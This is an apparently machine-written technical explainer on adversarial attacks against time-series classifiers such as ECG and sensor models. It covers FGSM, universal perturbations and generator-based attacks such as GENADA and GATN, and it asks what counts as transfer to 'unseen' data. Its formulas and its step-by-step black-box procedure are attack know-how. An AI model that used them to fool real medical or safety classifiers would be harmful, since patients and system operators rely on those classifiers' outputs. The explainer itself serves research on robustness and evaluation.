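# Transfer of adversarial perturbations between time-series datasets without retraining the attacker

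## What is an attack on a time-series model, and what counts as unseen data?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. Most research on these attacks concerns images, but they also work on time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as the electrical activity of a heart, the motion of a wrist or the power that a freezer draws. An attacker can compute the change afresh for every input, or train a second neural network, called an attack generator, to produce it in a single pass through the network. A generator would be much more useful to an attacker if it also worked on datasets it wasn't trained on, because the attacker would then need neither data from the target nor time to retrain. The published evidence on this is hard to interpret, partly because authors use "unseen" in several senses and count successes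 differently.

### A heartbeat and two archives

ECG200 is a dataset of 200 heartbeats. Each is a trace of 96 readings of electrical activity, labelled either normal or myocardial infarction (a heart attack). RDocumentation's *ecg200* reference page lists 133 normal beats and 67 infarctions. Time-series classification means learning from labelled traces like these to label new ones. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) represents a dataset as a set of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an ordered sequence of m values and yᵢ is its label. For ECG200, n is 200 and m is 96.

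ECG200 belongs to the UCR archive, which researchers at the University of California, Riverside, started in 2002 with 16 datasets. The archive had grown to 128 datasets by the time *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) described it. Each dataset has a training file and a test file, and in ECG200 each file holds 100 heartbeats. The archivists fixed the split so that two teams running the same method should get exactly the same result, and a mismatch points to a bug. They also supply a baseline, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test series the label of the most similar training series. It mislabels 12 of the 100 test heartbeats in ECG200, according to the figures in the archive's user guide, *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018).

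The archivists warn against testing on a few hand-picked datasets, and show why with a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every series. It beat the baseline on all 20 datasets they chose to report. Across the 85 datasets then in the archive, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. Attack papers often use small selections too, so the same caution applies.

The UEA archive, from the University of East Anglia, serves the same purpose for multivariate series, which have several channels. Its Heartbeat dataset has 61 channels and 405 time points per recording, and the task is again to tell normal from abnormal. Middlehurst and colleagues expanded the archive from 30 problems to 133 and renamed it Multiverse. The problems range from 8 to 17,984 time points, 2 to 1,345 channels and 2 to 39 classes, so a generator with a fixed input size would not accept most of them.

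### Perturbations, budgets and access

The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation δ to the original heartbeat x, and the classifier receives x′ = x + δ. Like x, δ is a list of 96 numbers. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev et al., 2026), a paper on attack generators for time series, limits δ to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget and p determines how size is measured. With the maximum norm (p = ∞), no reading may change by more than ε.

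The size of a perturbation budget is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data. Most of the UCR series are z-normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a heartbeat series normalised this way, ε = 0.3 lets every reading move by up to 0.3 standard deviations, and Baronov and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, scaled their features to between −1 and 1 and in one set of experiments allowed changes of 0.5, a quarter of the full range. Neither is a tiny change. A perturbation differs from noise in that the attacker chooses its direction, and models misclassify adversarial inputs far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

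The model under attack is called the victim. An attacker with white-box access can read the victim's internals, including its weights, and so can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a change in each reading. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the victim's outputs, perhaps only the predicted label. Such an attacker usually attacks a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains or owns, and hopes that the perturbation will also work on the victim. A surrogate trained to imitate the victim's outputs is called a student.

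Researchers define white-box and black-box attacks differently. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (Karim, Majumdar and Darabi, 2019) first describes a black-box attacker as one who knows the victim's architecture and training procedure, but its own black-box experiments allow the attacker only predicted labels. Baronov and colleagues pose a black-box problem, but they train their main generator using gradients passed through the victim model, and it works without those gradients only after training. Judging whether a generator is reusable therefore requires knowing which model it had access to during training and what it needs during an attack.

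An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance. For example, an attacker might want a heartbeat with an infarction to be labelled "normal" so that a monitor raises no alarm. With two classes the distinction almost disappears, because there is only one wrong label. Baronov and colleagues tested only two-class datasets and trained their generator towards the opposite label.

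### Five meanings of "unseen"

Suppose that an attacker has trained a generator against one heartbeat classifier. Five kinds of novelty could follow, here in rough order of difficulty.

The mildest kind of unseen data is a new series from the same dataset. For example, the attacker trains on some heartbeats and attacks other, held-out ones. The attacker still knows the labels, length, sampling rate and scaling, and has the same victim or surrogate. Karim and colleagues tested this by halving each UCR test set, training on one half and calling the other an "unseen dataset". The two halves can be very similar. All 5,000 beats in ECG5000, another UCR dataset, come from a single patient with severe heart failure, so the training and held-out beats come from the same heart. *ECGAN* (2023), which prepared beats in the same way, describes its data as patient-specific.

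In the next setting, the victim is a new model trained on the same dataset. The attacker knows the training data but not the victim's architecture or weights, and a successful attack demonstrates cross-model transfer. Models that learn the same task can have similar gradients, so a change that misleads one often misleads another. For this reason, Baronov and colleagues recommend training the surrogate on the victim's training set and, ideally, giving it the same architecture and settings. An attacker who has never seen the victim's data cannot follow this advice.

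New people or new sensor positions change the signal itself. The attacker knows the task, the classes, the kind of sensor and how its owners process the readings, but not the people who produce them. Two UCR datasets isolate the effect of changing the people. Four participants wore the same model of smartwatch and made the same six gestures in two sessions. GesturePebbleZ1 uses the first session for training and the second for testing, so everyone appears in both, while GesturePebbleZ2 trains on two people and tests on the other two. The nearest-neighbour error is 26.7% on GesturePebbleZ1 and 32.9% on GesturePebbleZ2. These figures don't measure an attack, but they give some idea of how much people differ when the watch and the gestures stay the same. Sah and Ghasemzadeh point out that position can matter as much, because a sensor on the chest and one on the wrist give very different readings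 of the same activity.

A fixed test set can already contain this kind of novelty. For EthanolLevel, a UCR dataset for detecting forged whisky, the archivists made sure that no type of bottle appears in both the training and test files. Two papers may therefore both report success on "held-out test data" even though their tests differ quite a bit in difficulty.

A new dataset with the same classes is the first case that is strictly an "unseen dataset", meaning one that was collected separately, has its own victim model, and was not used to train the attacker. Success on it is cross-dataset transfer. The attacker still knows what the labels mean and probably what sort of sensor to expect, but not the devices, filtering, people or setting. Even a careful re-recording can differ detectably from the original. For GunPoint, two actors in 2003 either drew a replica gun and aimed it or just pointed.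 The same actors repeated the actions in 2018, and the archivists tried to reproduce every aspect of the original session. A nearest-neighbour classifier can still tell the 2003 recordings from the 2018 ones with an error of 4.8%.

Researchers can remove some of these differences by hand. Sah and Ghasemzadeh picked three activity datasets with four activities in common, all sampled at 50 readings a second. They then cut the data into windows of 128 readings and put it on one scale. An attacker who does this has to know enough about the victim's data to match it.

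The hardest case is a new dataset with different classes, a different length and a different sampling rate, where the attacker may know only the general kind of signal. *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) lists ECG5000 with five classes and 140 readings per beat, and TwoLeadECG with two classes and 82 readings. A perturbation of 140 numbers does not fit a series of 82, so the attacker has to crop or compress it, and either step may stop it from working. A targeted attack may also lose its target, because the new dataset may not include the old label.

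Differences in sampling rate cause a subtler problem. *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (2018) uses two heart databases. The first has recordings from 47 people at 360 readings a second, which the paper sorts into five categories of beat. The second has recordings from 290 people at 1,000 readings a second, from which the paper takes infarctions and healthy controls. A bump that lasts a tenth of a second covers 36 readings in the first and 100 in the second. The paper resamples both to 125 readings a second before it reuses anything. Its aim is to help train a classifier for the second database, which is less demanding than attacking one without any training. An attacker could not resample ECG200 with confidence, because RDocumentation notes that the time between its readings is unknown.

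The ordering is approximate, because moving a sensor from the chest to the ankle may well change the signal more than switching from one wrist dataset to another.

### What counts as a success

If the victim classifies 80 of 100 series correctly before the attack and 50 after it, and the attack corrects none of the wrong predictions, then the attack changed 30 predictions from right to wrong. The other 20 errors were there before the attack.

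The attack success rate is the share of attacked series on which the attack reaches its goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. If a model predicts 80 of 100 series correctly and the attack makes 30 of those predictions wrong, it succeeds on 37.5% of the 80 series, or 30% of all 100. The second figure is also the fall in accuracy in percentage points. Both figures are legitimate, but readers cannot compare success rates without knowing the denominator.

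Baronov and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of all series whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Here at least 30 labels changed. The other 20 could have changed from one wrong label to another, so the rate is between 30% and 50%. With two classes it is exactly 30%, since any change to a wrong label would correct it.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh use a "success score", which is the number of adversarial series that the victim misclassifies divided by the total number of series. This score is 50% here because it counts the 20 original errors as successes. The last column of the table gives the same measures for an attacker who does nothing.

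| Measure | Calculation | With the attack | With no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, out of series first classified correctly | 30 / 80 | 37.5% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, out of all series | 30 / 100 | 30% | 0% |
| Fooling rate | 30 to 50 / 100 | 30% to 50% | 0% |
| Success score, as Sah and Ghasemzadeh define it | 50 / 100 | 50% | 20% |

A measure that starts above zero makes it especially hard to compare results across datasets. If one victim is 95% accurate and another is 70% accurate, an attacker that does nothing scores 5% on the first and 30% on the second, and the gap looks like a difference in transfer. It can also be unclear which series a study has counted. On one of Sah and Ghasemzadeh's datasets, a support vector classifier (a standard non-neural model) labels 76.4% of the test series correctly, so attack scores on it should start near 24%, but they report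 7.6% for one attack. Presumably they left out some series before scoring, but we can't tell which from the formula.

Karim and colleagues count only predictions that go from right to wrong. They rejected counting every changed label as "overly optimistic", because it rewards an attack on any classifier that flips at the slightest alteration. But they report raw counts, which are hard to compare across datasets. One of their black-box attacks produced 25 adversarial series on ECG5000 and 4 on ECG200, which makes ECG5000 look like the easier target. They trained the generator on half of each test set, about 2,250 series for ECG5000 and 50 for ECG200, so the shares are roughly 1% and 8%. With only 50 series, each one shifts the ECG200 result by two percentage points.

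The success count for a targeted attack must also leave out series that already had the target label before the attack. In ECG200, for example, about two-thirds of the heartbeats are normal. An attacker who targets the label "normal" and counts every series that ends up with it could report a success rate of around 66% against an accurate classifier without changing any readings.

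## Why do most attacks start afresh for every input, and which can be reused?

The most common attacks on time-series classifiers compute a gradient for one series, use it and discard it. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker computes the gradient of the victim's error, then moves every reading by the whole perturbation budget in the direction that increases the error:

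x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the victim, y is the label and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per reading, and the attack keeps only the signs. If the first three numbers are 0.02, −0.5 and 0.001 and ε is 0.1, the first three readings change by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the victim for each series.

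FGSM relies on the gradient staying much the same over the whole step. The iterated version (iFGSM, also known as the basic iterative method) takes T smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient for each:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x, x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)))

The clipping pulls back any reading that has moved more than ε from its original value. This attack needs T gradients per series.

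In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran both attacks on the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive. They trained a residual network (ResNet) for each dataset and set ε to 0.1. Accuracy fell by an average of 43.2 percentage points under FGSM and 56.9 under the iterated attack. They didn't use the test labels, since the victim's prediction can replace y. On FordA, a dataset of engine noise, FGSM stopped working at large values of ε, while the iterated attack reduced accuracy to almost zero.

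### Why one gradient does not serve every series

If the victim were linear, computing a score w · x with one weight per reading, the attacker could reuse a single gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM shifts this score by ε · m · n, where n is the number of readings and m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the shift is 4.8 for a heartbeat with 96 readings and 1.2 for a series with 24. This fits the finding by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues that networks trained on short series were harder to fool. In their example from ItalyPowerDemand, which has 24 readings per series, both attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3.

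A linear score has the same gradient, w, for every series, so the best perturbation is always ε · sign(w) or its negative, depending only on the label. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Adding one pattern to the 3s and its negative to the 7s raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are only approximately linear, so the gradient differs from one heartbeat to the next. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual attack as solving a new problem "from scratch" for every input. Attacks on forecasters, which predict future values instead of a label, also typically use a separate perturbation for each input window, according to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

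Karim and colleagues wrote that FGSM and a related gradient attack "require retraining", and they presented their own generator as an exception. The phrase is misleading because FGSM has no trained part; the attacker repeats the gradient computation for each input. FGSM also moves to a new dataset without any adjustment, as its use on the 85 UCR datasets shows, provided that the attacker can get gradients from the victim or a surrogate for it. An attacker without access to the victim's internals may well have to train a surrogate, which is the step that requires suitable data. Karim and colleagues' generator, an adversarial transformation network that takes the gradient as a second input, needs one gradient per series, just as FGSM does, although in most of their settings that gradient comes from the student.

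### One perturbation for a whole dataset

The closer a network is to linear, the more a single perturbation should achieve on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how far this goes for images. They looked for one perturbation v, no larger than ε, such that

Pr[f(x + v) ≠ f(x)] ≥ r, for x drawn from μ

where μ is the distribution of inputs and r is the share of inputs that the attacker wants to fool. Their algorithm goes through a training set one image at a time. If the current v already changes the image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the decision boundary, adds that change to v and shrinks the result to fit the budget. It repeats the process until v fools enough of the training images. The attacker then needs no gradients at all, only an addition.

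Perturbations computed from 10,000 images changed the predicted label on 78% to 94% of the validation images, depending on the network. This is success on held-out data, since the validation images were new to the attack but came from the same collection, ImageNet, and the victim network was the same. The definition also refers to one distribution and one classifier.

In *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series* (2021), Rathore, Basak and colleagues adapted the method to 54 UCR datasets with more than two classes. They used the ResNets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had trained, and made a separate perturbation for each dataset with a budget of 0.1. The table gives the victim's test accuracy, in per cent, for six of the datasets.

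| Dataset | No attack | Universal perturbation | FGSM | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 97.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Car | 93.3 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 0 |
| Trace | 100 | 34 | 58 | 52 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 78.9 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 14.4 |
| ECG5000 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 73.2 | 32 |
| FaceFour | 95.5 | 95.5 | 70.5 | 42 |

The universal perturbation lowered accuracy on 45 of the 54 datasets, and on 10 it did more damage than FGSM, even though FGSM computes a fresh gradient for each series. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on the other nine datasets, including FaceFour. On the heartbeats of ECG5000, it fell by only six points. Where the method works, it needs little data. With a perturbation computed from less than 10% of the Fish training series, the victim model misclassified about 70% of the test series, including the 2.3% it would have misclassified anyway.

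SmallKitchenAppliances has three classes (kettles, microwaves and toasters), and the victim's accuracy fell to exactly a third. A classifier that gave every series the same label would also score a third if the classes were equally common, so the perturbation may push every series towards one label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something similar in images, where universal perturbations mostly drove inputs to a few "dominant" labels. They suggest these labels occupy large regions of the input space. If the attack works the same way on time series, it exploits a feature of one trained classifier, and a classifier for another dataset has different labels and regions.

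### A perturbation that plays on a loop

A universal perturbation also helps an attacker who can't see the signal in time to tailor a perturbation to it. Someone who wants to disrupt a voice-command system, for example, can't compute a perturbation for a word before the speaker has said it. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) describes a perturbation that plays in the background on a loop. It has to work wherever in the loop the recording begins and survive filtering.

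They represent the perturbation by its Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and timing of each frequency in it. At each training step they shift the perturbation by a random time and add it to a training series. They then adjust the coefficients to increase the victim's error. A penalty applies wherever a frequency in the perturbed series is more than twice as strong as in the original:

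penalty = Σ max(0, |FFT(x + v)| − 2 · |FFT(x)|)

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) converts a series into its frequency coefficients. For the last fifth of training, the two spectra are compared on a logarithmic scale so that weak frequencies also count. The constraint keeps the perturbation within frequencies that the data already contains, which a defender can't filter out without damaging the signal.

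Coda and colleagues trained one perturbation on Speech Commands, a dataset of one-second spoken words, and another on Corona Duff, which records the electrical emissions of 20 household devices. They tested both at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, meaning that the signal has ten times the power of the perturbation. Their success rate counts only series that the victim classified correctly before the attack. On speech, it was 30% to 37% against the model used in training and 15% to 20% against a second model with the same architecture and training data. On the device recordings, it was 70% to 73% against both. Without the random shifts, the success rate on speech fell from 35% to below 15% as soon as the recording and the loop were misaligned.

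The frequency constraint also helped the attack survive filtering. When the defender removed high frequencies from speech, the attack still succeeded at least 32% of the time, while the success rates of FGSM and an ordinary universal perturbation fell from 40% to below 20% at the strongest filter settings. Without filtering, FGSM was the stronger attack, particularly at small perturbation sizes, but it requires computing a gradient for every input.

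The same constraint ties the perturbation to its dataset. The speech recordings have 16,000 readings a second and the device recordings have 192,000. If an attacker replayed the speech perturbation reading by reading at the higher rate, a 500 Hz component would become a 6,000 Hz one. Most of the information in both datasets is at low frequencies, so a simple filter might then remove the perturbation. Coda and colleagues did not test either perturbation on the other dataset.

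### A network that predicts the perturbation

An attack generator is more flexible than a universal perturbation because it can produce a different change for each series. In GENADA, the generative attack of Baronov and colleagues, the generator G takes in a series of d readings and outputs d unrestricted numbers. The hyperbolic tangent squeezes each one to between −1 and 1, and the budget scales the result:

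δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

During training, the perturbed series goes into the victim, whose weights stay frozen. The target is the opposite label, ¬y, so training adjusts the generator's weights θ to minimise

L(f(x + ε · tanh(G_θ(x))), ¬y)

The error signal travels back through the victim to the generator, and only the generator is updated. After training, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, so every reading moves by exactly ε. They can't do this earlier because the sign function is flat almost everywhere and would block the error signal. The finished attack is therefore a list of +ε and −ε, as in FGSM, but GENADA predicts the signs from the series instead of taking them from the victim's gradient.

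The iterative version, iGENADA, feeds the perturbed series back into the generator T times and moves each reading by at most ε/T each time. Backpropagating through all T steps would take a lot of memory, so training starts with three steps and adds one per epoch (one full pass through the training set) until it reaches T, usually 5 or 15. The error signal passes only through the last few steps.

Baronov and colleagues tested the attacks on three UCR datasets: GunPoint, PowerCons (household power use) and Strawberry (food spectra). The attacked models were an LSTM (a recurrent network), ResCNN (a convolutional network) and PatchTST (a transformer). The table gives fooling rates as percentages of all test series.

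| Dataset | Victim | FGSM | iFGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
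| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

The iterated gradient attack beats both generators in six of the nine rows. Averaged over all nine, it fools the victim on 80% of series, against 74% for iGENADA, 71% for GENADA and 48% for FGSM. The generators come fairly close, but their figures are favourable because Baronov and colleagues tried several generator architectures and report the best result for each attack. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which architecture to choose. The generators' biggest win, against the LSTM on PowerCons, is also suspect because ten gradient steps did much worse than one there, which suggests that the iterated attack was malfunctioning. The budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 are also three to four times the 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used.

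Baronov and colleagues add that their generators "remain effective" when the generator and the victim have different architectures, and they take this as support for black-box use. However, the generator still learned from that victim's gradients, which weakens the evidence. The paper gives no separate figures for cross-model transfer.

Their results are also for attacks within each dataset. They did not, for example, use a generator trained on PowerCons to attack a GunPoint classifier, although both datasets have two classes and series of similar length (144 and 150 readings). The paper's appendix contains a proof and plots of example perturbations, but no cross-dataset experiment.

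The theory has the same scope. It treats training as maximising an average,

J(θ) = E[L(f(x + G_θ(x)), y)], for x drawn from D

where D is a single data distribution and f is a fixed classifier. The proof compares the generator with an ideal attacker who finds the best perturbation for every series. Under some assumptions about the loss, the average gap between them is at most Sη²/2 + g²/(2μ). Here η measures how closely the best possible generator can match the ideal perturbations, and g is the size of the gradient that remains when training stops. S and μ are constants that describe the shape of the loss and of the training objective. A better generator or longer training shrinks the gap, but only on average over D and only against f. A new dataset with its own victim changes both, so the bound no longer applies.

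### Learning from another attack

A generator can also learn by imitating a slower attack. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes this for streaming audio, where the attacker must alter upcoming sound after hearing only what came before. The method first runs a conventional attack on complete recordings, then trains a recurrent network to predict the resulting perturbations from the earlier part of each recording. Using the trained network instead of optimization can save a lot of time, as one of the conventional attacks the paper cites takes about an hour per speech recording.

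The distilled version of GENADA applies the idea to classifiers. Baronov and colleagues run iFGSM once on every training series and store the perturbations. They then train the generator to reproduce them by minimising the squared difference, with an optional penalty on large perturbations. This second step does not use the victim. The distilled generator keeps tanh during the attack because iFGSM often moves a reading by less than the full budget, which the sign function could not reproduce.

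On Strawberry, which has 613 training series, the best distilled generators nearly matched the attack they imitated. On GunPoint, which has only 50, the best ones kept most of the attack's fooling rate and the weaker ones lost a lot of it. Baronov and colleagues describe the imitated attack's fooling rate as a hard upper limit, yet one of their generators exceeded it against two Strawberry victim models. The limit holds only for a perfect copy, because an imperfect one can exceed it by chance.

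*Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small convolutional network trained to imitate nVITA, a gradient-free attack on forecasters. nVITA uses an evolutionary search to find the few values in an input window that most affect the forecast, querying the forecaster repeatedly as it searches. Xiao and colleagues let nVITA change one value per window and stored 100 examples for each combination of dataset and forecaster. They then trained the network on these examples to predict which value to change and by how much.

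Xiao and colleagues measured the damage by the forecaster's relative error, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for forecasts no better than always predicting the mean. On German electricity consumption, with changes of up to 20% of the data's range, the search raised one recurrent forecaster's error from 0.541 to 0.883, while the network trained to imitate the search raised it to 0.620. Across the three forecasters for this dataset, the network achieved 23% to 44% of the search's increase. On New Zealand temperatures, with smaller changes allowed, it sometimes did better than the search. Neither attack had much effect on oil prices. Xiao and colleagues call the performance comparable overall, but acknowledge that the network learned poorly on some datasets. On oil prices and exchange rates, it picked the same value as the search at most 20% of the time. They tried the trained networks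 on other forecasters for the same data, but not on other datasets.

### What the attacker pays, and when

The reusable attacks shift the cost from the moment of the attack to an earlier stage.

| Attack | Cost in advance | Cost per attacked series |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 1 gradient |
| iFGSM | none | T gradients |
| Universal perturbation | repeated passes over a training set, with gradients | 1 addition |
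| GENADA | 1 gradient per training series in every epoch | 1 generator pass (T for iGENADA) |
| Distilled GENADA | T gradients per training series, then training without the victim | 1 generator pass |
| Imitation of nVITA | a search with many queries for each of 100 windows, then training without the victim | 1 generator pass |

A generator pass can be slower than computing a single gradient. Xiao and colleagues timed FGSM at about 0.004 seconds per window, while their imitation network took up to a second. The network was still faster than the iterated gradient attack, which took about 2 seconds with 200 steps, and the search, which took 3.5 seconds on electricity data and up to 16 on oil prices. Baronov and colleagues, however, found that their generators were the fastest of the attacks they timed.

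Training a generator in advance can take a lot of computation. Baronov and colleagues trained GENADA for up to 200 epochs, which on Strawberry's 613 training series comes to as many as 122,600 gradients. An attacker using iFGSM with ten steps could attack 12,260 series with that many gradients, and Strawberry's test set has 370. The generators usually stopped improving after 10 to 100 epochs, so an attacker who knew when to stop would have to attack between 613 and 6,130 series before the generator saved gradients over iFGSM. Distillation from a ten-step attack needs 6,130 gradients, as many as iFGSM uses on 613 series, not counting the computation needed to train the generator itself. An attacker who has to train a new generator for each dataset must repeat this computation each time.

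## How does the gradient adversarial transformation network work, and what did its "unseen dataset" test show?

The claim that an attacker can skip this retraining goes back to Karim and colleagues. They trained a generator called the gradient adversarial transformation network (GATN) and reported that it fooled classifiers on an "unseen dataset" without further training. However, they trained new generators for each of the 42 UCR datasets they used, and the unseen series were the held-out half of the same dataset's test file.

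### The network it builds on

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, introduced the design for images. An adversarial transformation network is a neural network g that takes an input x and returns an altered version, g(x). The attacker trains it against a victim f, whose weights stay fixed, by minimising a loss with two parts:

L = β · Lₓ(g(x), x) + L_y(f(g(x)), f(x))

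Lₓ measures how much the input has changed. L_y measures how far the victim's new output is from the attacker's desired output, which the attacker derives from the original output f(x). The network would learn to copy its input if trained on Lₓ alone, and could replace every input with something that looks like the target class if trained on L_y alone. The weight β balances the two terms, with larger values favouring smaller changes.

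The attacker also needs a specific output to aim for. Baluja and Fischer define it with a "reranking" function, which is gentler than the obvious choice of giving the target class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The function multiplies the highest probability in the original output by a number α greater than 1, assigns the result to the target class, and then rescales all the values to add up to 1.

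Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the target is the second class and α is 1.5. Replacing the target's 0.2 with 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 gives (0.7, 1.05, 0.1). Dividing these values by their sum, 1.85, gives about (0.38, 0.57, 0.05). The second class now has the highest probability, and the other two keep their order.

This output is much closer to the original than (0, 1, 0) is (a straight-line distance of 0.49, compared with 1.07), so the generator can probably reach it with a smaller change to the input. If the classifier already favours the target class, reranking raises that class's probability. For example, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) becomes about (0.15, 0.78, 0.07). Such inputs don't need a targeted attack, and Baluja and Fischer left them out when they calculated success rates.

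Each target class had its own generator, so attacking a handwritten-digit classifier took ten. For one generator design, the average success rate rose from 69.1% at β = 0.01 to 95.9% at β = 0.001, but the digits became harder to recognise. Training requires the victim classifier's outputs and gradients but no correct labels. Once trained, the generator needs only the image.

The generators transferred poorly to networks they were not trained against. One set succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the victim network used in training, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four other networks trained on the same digits. The success rate was 15.7% against one of the four that differed from the victim only in its random starting weights. Training a generator against three networks at once raised success against the two networks left out of that training, from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

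### The gradient as a second input

Karim and colleagues kept this loss and set α to 1.5, but gave the generator a second input, the gradient of the target class's probability:

x̃ = ∂fₜ/∂x

Here fₜ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class t. (The paper prints the fraction upside down.) For a heartbeat from ECG200, the generator receives 96 readings and 96 gradient values, and returns 96 altered readings. The gradient indicates which readings to change to raise the target's probability. FGSM uses similar information but moves every reading by the same amount, whereas GATN can learn how far to move each one.

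The gradient is less informative when the classifier is confident. If zₖ is the score for class k before the classifier converts its scores into probabilities pₖ, then

∂pₜ/∂x = pₜ · (∂zₜ/∂x − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂x)

If the target's probability is 0.001, every gradient value is multiplied by 0.001, so the generator may receive numbers close to zero. FGSM is less sensitive to this because it keeps only the signs. Karim and colleagues expected the gradient to produce better attacks with smaller changes, but they did not compare GATN with a version without it.

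GATN has no fixed perturbation budget. Its loss discourages large changes, and Karim and colleagues tried five values of β, from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Even the largest value allows quite large changes. In the example above, leaving the output at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) adds the squared distance to the desired output, 0.24, to the loss. A mean squared change of 0.12 to the input adds only 0.012 at β = 0.1. The loss therefore does little to keep changes small if larger ones will switch the label.

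### A student for a classifier without gradients

One of the two victims was a fully convolutional network, from which a white-box attacker can take gradients directly. The other, a nearest-neighbour classifier based on dynamic time warping, provides no gradients for the attacker to use. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses two series in time until they match as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences, so two heartbeats with the same shape but slightly different timing count as similar.

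Karim and colleagues therefore trained a student to imitate it. The student was a LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Its loss combines imitation of the victim, known as the teacher, with learning from the correct labels:

L_transfer = γ · L_distillation + (1 − γ) · L_student

In the white-box setting, γ was 0.5 and the student learned from both the correct labels and the victim's class probabilities. These probabilities were softened by dividing the scores behind them by a "temperature" of 10. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 normally become probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, but at a temperature of 10 they become 40%, 33% and 27%. This shows the student more clearly how the victim ranks the wrong classes.

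A nearest-neighbour classifier has no such probabilities, so Karim and colleagues derived them from distances. For each class, they took the distance to the nearest training series, reversed its sign and converted the results into probabilities. If the nearest normal beat is at distance 1 and the nearest infarction at distance 2, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. The nearest class always has the highest probability, so the predicted label stays the same.

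In the black-box setting, the attacker saw only predicted labels, and γ was 1. Using ECG200, the black-box attack works like this:

1. The attacker submits 50 heartbeats to the victim and records the predicted labels.
2. The attacker trains the student on those heartbeats and labels.
3. The student calculates the gradient of the target class for each heartbeat.
4. The generator combines the heartbeat and its gradient into an altered heartbeat.
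5. The student classifies the altered heartbeat, and the attacker uses the two-part loss to update the generator. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until training ends.
6. The victim classifies the altered heartbeats, and the attacker counts how many predictions went from right to wrong.

This procedure relies on perturbations transferring from the student to the victim. Of the four attacks, only the white-box attack on the convolutional network trains its generator directly against the victim, so it does not rely on this transfer.

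### The series that the test withheld

Karim and colleagues trained each victim on the dataset's training file, then split the test file into two halves with about the same mix of classes. They trained the student and the generator on the first half, which they confusingly named D_eval. The second half, D_test, was the "unseen dataset".

The paper uses "unseen" in two ways. It first applies the word to the whole test file, because the victim did not train on it, and later to D_test, because the generator and the student did not train on that half. Karim and colleagues specify that they mean new data "for the respective targeted time series classification models", which describes the test correctly, but a reader who sees only the phrase "unseen dataset" could easily miss this qualification.

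The code that Karim and colleagues published follows the same plan. One script trains the student and the generator on a random half of a UCR test file, and another evaluates that generator on the other half. The accompanying guide does not mention evaluating a generator on a different UCR dataset.

The test therefore measured generalisation to held-out series. Repeating it on 42 datasets showed the method could be applied widely, but did not make the test harder for an individual generator. With four attacks and five values of β, the experiments required 840 generators (42 × 4 × 5). Karim and colleagues did not apply any of them to another dataset.

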